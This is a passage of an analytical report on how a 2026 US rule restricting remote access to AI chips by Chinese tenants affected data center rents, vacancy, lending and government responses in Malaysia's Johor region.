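The low vacancy rate is weak evidence about the rule's effects. Operators count a hall as occupied while a tenant is paying for it, so Chinese companies with multi-year leases could stop installing servers without raising the vacancy rate. The figure may also predate the rule, because Cushman & Wakefield's latest survey of Johor covered the first half of the year. That survey, summarized in EdgeProp's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom* (2026), found 1,110 megawatts in operation. If 0.7 percent of this was vacant, only about 8 megawatts were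 free. If a single 100-megawatt tenant left, the vacancy rate would rise to nearly 10 percent, close to the regional average.

S&P's warning about Johor concerned such departures. Caixin reports that S&P expected lower rents, lost customers and additional capital spending to make it harder for operators to repay their debts. On November 26 another ratings agency, Fitch, predicted that data center investment in the Asia-Pacific region would slow and become more selective, according to The Star's *US chip curbs will slow Asia data-center investment, Fitch says* (2026). Neither agency was describing tenants who had already left.

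Funding for data centers in Malaysia was already getting tight before the rule. A month earlier, S&P expected the country's data centers and their chips to need more funding over the next three years than domestic banks' lending limits allowed, according to The Star's *Malaysia's data centre, GPU funding expected to exceed bank lending limits* (2026). A bank near its limit has to turn down some projects, and the rule gave it a reason to turn down those with Chinese tenants first.

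Samuel Tan, who runs the local property consultancy Olive Tree, similarly told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". He said projects with many Chinese customers or no clear way to comply could struggle to get funding. A property consultant has an interest in sounding calm, but his description matches what lenders told reporters.

### How governments and operators responded

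Malaysia's government told companies to comply. Investment and Trade Minister Johari Ghani said on November 18 that the government would inform all 117 approved data center projects of the requirements and that the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so the government had good reason to avoid a dispute that could cut off its chip supply.

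Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of data center tenants re-exporting chips, and he asked for names and shipping documents. He offered no such defense of rentals, and planned to ask Washington how the rule would apply to data centers that serve third parties. Singapore's government was still studying the details on November 17 (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

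People in the Malaysian industry expected data centers with established customers and a broad range of services to avoid the worst effects. An operator that mainly hosts shopping and social media services can continue for some time without new Nvidia chips, unlike a neocloud that borrowed money to buy B300s for one Chinese AI developer.

Chen Jingwei, a data center expert, told Yicai Global (*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026) that he expected operators to look for customers outside China or adopt other chips. These include Chinese chips, which he thought still needed time to mature. An unnamed person in the AI chip industry told the same outlet that Southeast Asia could not use all the output of its AI data centers without Chinese demand. That would make the Chinese share of demand large, but the person gave no figure, and operators can also sell to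 American customers if Jain is right.

A senior industry insider also told Yicai on November 28 that Nvidia had notified partners, including Dell and Supermicro, of a temporary suspension of shipments because of the new BIS rules. The insider did not cite Chinese rentals as Nvidia's motive. The insider may have been repeating the Financial Times, which had published the story two days earlier. If not, the account further supports the view that the rule caused the halt.

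### Other shocks in the same weeks

President Trump's November plan to restrict US companies from building data centers abroad aimed to keep AI infrastructure in the United States. The details and timing were still open in early December, and the broker Kenanga expected more clarity in 2027, according to Xinhua. Kenanga thought US companies were unlikely to withdraw completely because they need some data centers near their users, face regulatory limits on moving and lack electricity at home.

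Even an unfinished plan could affect Johor, because US companies are exempt from the country license requirement and so are the obvious replacements for Chinese tenants. If Washington discourages US companies from expanding abroad, landlords will find it harder to fill their data halls, and lenders will worry more about any tenant who might leave.

AI shares were also falling, and The Business Times reports that the sell-off had made some lenders nervous before the rule. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed on November 24, the day of Liquid Compute's second price reading. Either event could have lowered rents or delayed loans.

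| Event | Likely effect on rents for installed chips | Likely effect on loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote-access control | Lower | Harder for operators with large Chinese customers |
| Country license requirement and shipment halt | Higher | Harder for nearly all non-US buyers in the listed countries |
| Blacklisting of Megaspeed | Unclear | Harder for its landlords and partners |
| US plan to restrict building abroad | Little immediate effect | Harder for landlords that need US tenants |
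| Fall in AI shares | Lower | Harder for AI projects everywhere |

The loans are better evidence of the role of Chinese customers than the rents are, because lenders asked about those customers directly. But the reported loans are a selected group, because Bloomberg was looking for projects that served Chinese companies. A Malaysian operator with only local tenants would have been less newsworthy, even if its bank had also stopped lending.

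Garcia Herrero suggests watching rents, Malaysia's server imports, license approvals for Chinese tenants and canceled leases. Canceled leases would be the most useful for estimating the Chinese share, because they would show which tenants left and how many megawatts those tenants had used. Malaysia's server imports will probably fall even if no Chinese tenant leaves, since every non-US buyer there now needs a license.
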